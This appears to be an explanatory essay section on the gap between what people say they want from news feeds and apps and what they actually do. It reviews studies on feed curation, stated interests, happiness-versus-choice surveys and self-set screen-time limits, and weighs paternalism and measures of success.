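*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, but didn't engage with such posts significantly more.

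In interviews, 20 participants designed a feed for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They chose from 15 posts, then compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources near the top, and participants found them more satisfying. Unlike the Twitter feeds based on stated preferences, the participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed.

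These results are weak evidence of how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who didn't show one. They also don't show that the participants would enjoy the feeds they designed. Participants gave up nothing by filling a fictional person's feed with fact-checks, and people tend to like what they have just made. The political mix may also reflect the task, since designing a feed for someone else encourages people to be more even-handed than they would be when choosing their own reading.

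In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analyzed six months of records from a news app whose users had selected the topics that interested them. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Yet the average Jaccard index between stated interests and the top three clicked categories was only 0.23. This index divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one, so 1 is a perfect match.

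Both results can hold because the 77% depends on one category, while the overlap depends on both lists in full. Three invented readers show the difference:

| Stated interests | Most-clicked categories, in order | Top category matches? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, science, travel | Politics, sports, crime | Yes | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Politics, science, travel, health, arts | Politics | Yes | 1/5 = 0.20 |
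| Sports, science, crime | Politics, sports, crime | No | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The second reader clicked only on a stated interest but still has a low overlap, because they haven't yet opened anything on the other four topics. Many of the app's users had very few clicks. Among users with at least five clicks, the average overlap was higher, at 0.30.

The 77% is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Park paired each user with someone else's list of interests, the top category still matched 62% of the time, probably because one popular category received 69% of all clicks. The overlap with shuffled lists was 0.16. Users' stated interests therefore do predict what they open, but only somewhat better than another person's list would.

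Neither figure shows which source would serve readers better. An app that followed only stated interests would stop showing the first reader sports and crime. The reader might miss them or be relieved, and the records can't show which, because a click means only that someone opened an article.

### Choosing against one's own predicted happiness

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, a system could treat any choice that makes them less happy as a mistake. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this assumption with 2,699 people, including patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample and Cornell students. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would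 make them happier or more satisfied. Some answered only one of these questions, as a check on whether asking both affected the answers.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, they usually did so in a consistent direction.

| First option or second option | Expected the first to be better but chose the second | Expected the second to be better but chose the first |
|---|---|---|
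| Sleep or income (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (students) | 23% | 1% |
| Friends or income (Denver) | 14% | 2% |
| Family or money (students) | 12% | 5% |
| Interesting work or a practical career (students) | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

The student figures leave out those who expected both options to make them equally happy. The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method, since little besides enjoyment was at stake. In that case, the disagreements nearly vanished.

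The people in the table's second column expected to be less happy with the option they chose. Overestimating how much happiness money will bring therefore can't fully explain these answers, though it is a common explanation for choosing money over happiness. *Ecological Engineering* makes this argument, treating a strong preference for income as evidence that people expect more from it than they get. Benjamin and colleagues found that sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices, even after accounting for expected happiness.

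Some of these choices may still be mistakes. Other researchers have proposed that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, when making decisions. But UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that the researchers may be wrong to assume people are after happiness. A student who takes a practical career to support their parents, for example, hasn't misjudged anything.

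All the choices in the study were hypothetical, so it compares two kinds of statement rather than words with actions. It therefore shows that "follow what people say" can mean different things. The commuter might say that driving would make them happier but that they would still choose the bus because they think it is right. A system that asked only about happiness would plan for them to drive.

### Paid breaks and self-set limits

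The strongest evidence on how people fare comes from the experiment with self-set screen-time limits, which Brown cited in support of considered choices. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reviews its results. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and measured their phone use with an app. They offered limits to some participants, and paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks.

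The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after they ended, these participants still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Participants offered the limits were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep them for three more weeks. If their everyday scrolling had fully reflected what they wanted, limits on it would have been worth nothing to them.

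From these results, the researchers estimated that people would use social media 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Even the limits people set for themselves may be too loose, since *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper, reports that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

Using social media less made people slightly better off. Both groups reported less compulsive phone use. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. It rose by 0.04 in the group with limits, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly in either group. In a separate experiment, giving up Facebook for four weeks also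 raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

People can also overuse something that is good for them overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value a year, beyond anything they pay for it.

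The experiment measured at most six weeks of reduced use, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so adding a limit button to an app without that guidance would probably have a smaller effect.

### The case for leaving choices alone

People's stated wishes sometimes describe who they would like to be rather than what they would enjoy. Someone might tell a streaming service that they want documentaries, then come home tired and watch a comedy. If they enjoy it and don't regret it, a service that hid the comedies would make their evenings worse. The model with two selves leaves out this loss because it counts only the reflective self's benefit.

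Overriding someone's choices can also be paternalistic, which means interfering with them for their own good. One objection is that whoever interferes may be wrong about what is good for the person. The screen-time estimates show how easily this could happen. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A rule that cut everyone's daily use by the average of 48 minutes would take more than 38 minutes of wanted time from each person in the first group and still leave each person in the second with more than 52 minutes of unwanted use.

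Another objection is that adults are entitled to make some bad decisions. A person who wants to stay up watching videos may reasonably resent software that decides otherwise, even when the software is right.

Limits that people set for themselves largely avoid both objections. In the experiment, a new limit took effect the following day, so users stayed in control, but their plans took priority over their impulses. Compass let people write their own preferences for their YouTube feeds. With both tools, the user decides what to block, so nobody has to guess which desires that person would rather not have.

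The charge of paternalism is also weaker when a company has helped produce the behavior. Allcott and colleagues point to a March 2026 court decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. If a company designs a feed to make stopping difficult, changing the design doesn't override a free choice the way hiding someone's comedies does. But this argument only supports removing the features that make stopping difficult, not replacing everything people watch with what they say they should watch.

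### Choosing a measure of success

A direct test would randomly assign people to a system that follows their words or one that follows their actions, and run both long enough for the novelty to wear off. The experiment with self-set limits comes closest. Researchers would also need a way to measure who was better off, and each of the obvious measures is biased toward one of the two systems.

People's later satisfaction is a natural measure of whether they are better off, because by then they know how things turned out. But a satisfaction rating is a statement, with the weaknesses of other statements. Someone who has spent a month with a feed full of science and world news may call it time well spent because they would like that to be true, which gives an advantage to systems that follow people's words. The rating may also differ between the moment they close the app and the following week.

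Continued use has the opposite bias, because people return to a feed out of habit as well as satisfaction. Paying to keep a tool is better evidence because it is a deliberate choice to spend money, though it depends partly on how much money someone has. Researchers could instead measure an outcome such as hours of sleep, which is neither an opinion of the system nor a decision to use it. But they would then have to decide how much sleep matters, and many people in the job survey chose to give some up for a higher salary.

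Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a travel app should recommend an outing only if the benefit is likely to exceed the cost of getting there, or if the user is unlikely to have a much better alternative. They tested these rules on simulated travelers because nobody can observe what would have happened to real people without the recommendation.

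Either rule would improve on recommending whatever is popular, but both require the app to have the user's actual values. Recommending the bus to the commuter causes no regret if their questionnaire answers reflect how they weigh the options, but it does if their trips reflect this instead. The app would have to choose between the answers and the trips before it could calculate the regret.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking for changes that do well on measures of both what people say and what they do. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank content can make people more likely to keep using a platform. They also cite an experiment in which showing people fewer politically hostile posts did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts. The self-set limits also did well on both measures,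 because people reported less compulsive use and were willing to pay to keep the limits.

The two kinds of measure won't always agree. Suppose the commuter's app plans around the bus for one month and the car for the next. Afterward, the commuter rates the bus month as better but sets the app to plan for the car. The rating supports following the questionnaire, while the setting supports following the trips, so the experiment has reproduced the gap between words and actions that it was meant to resolve.
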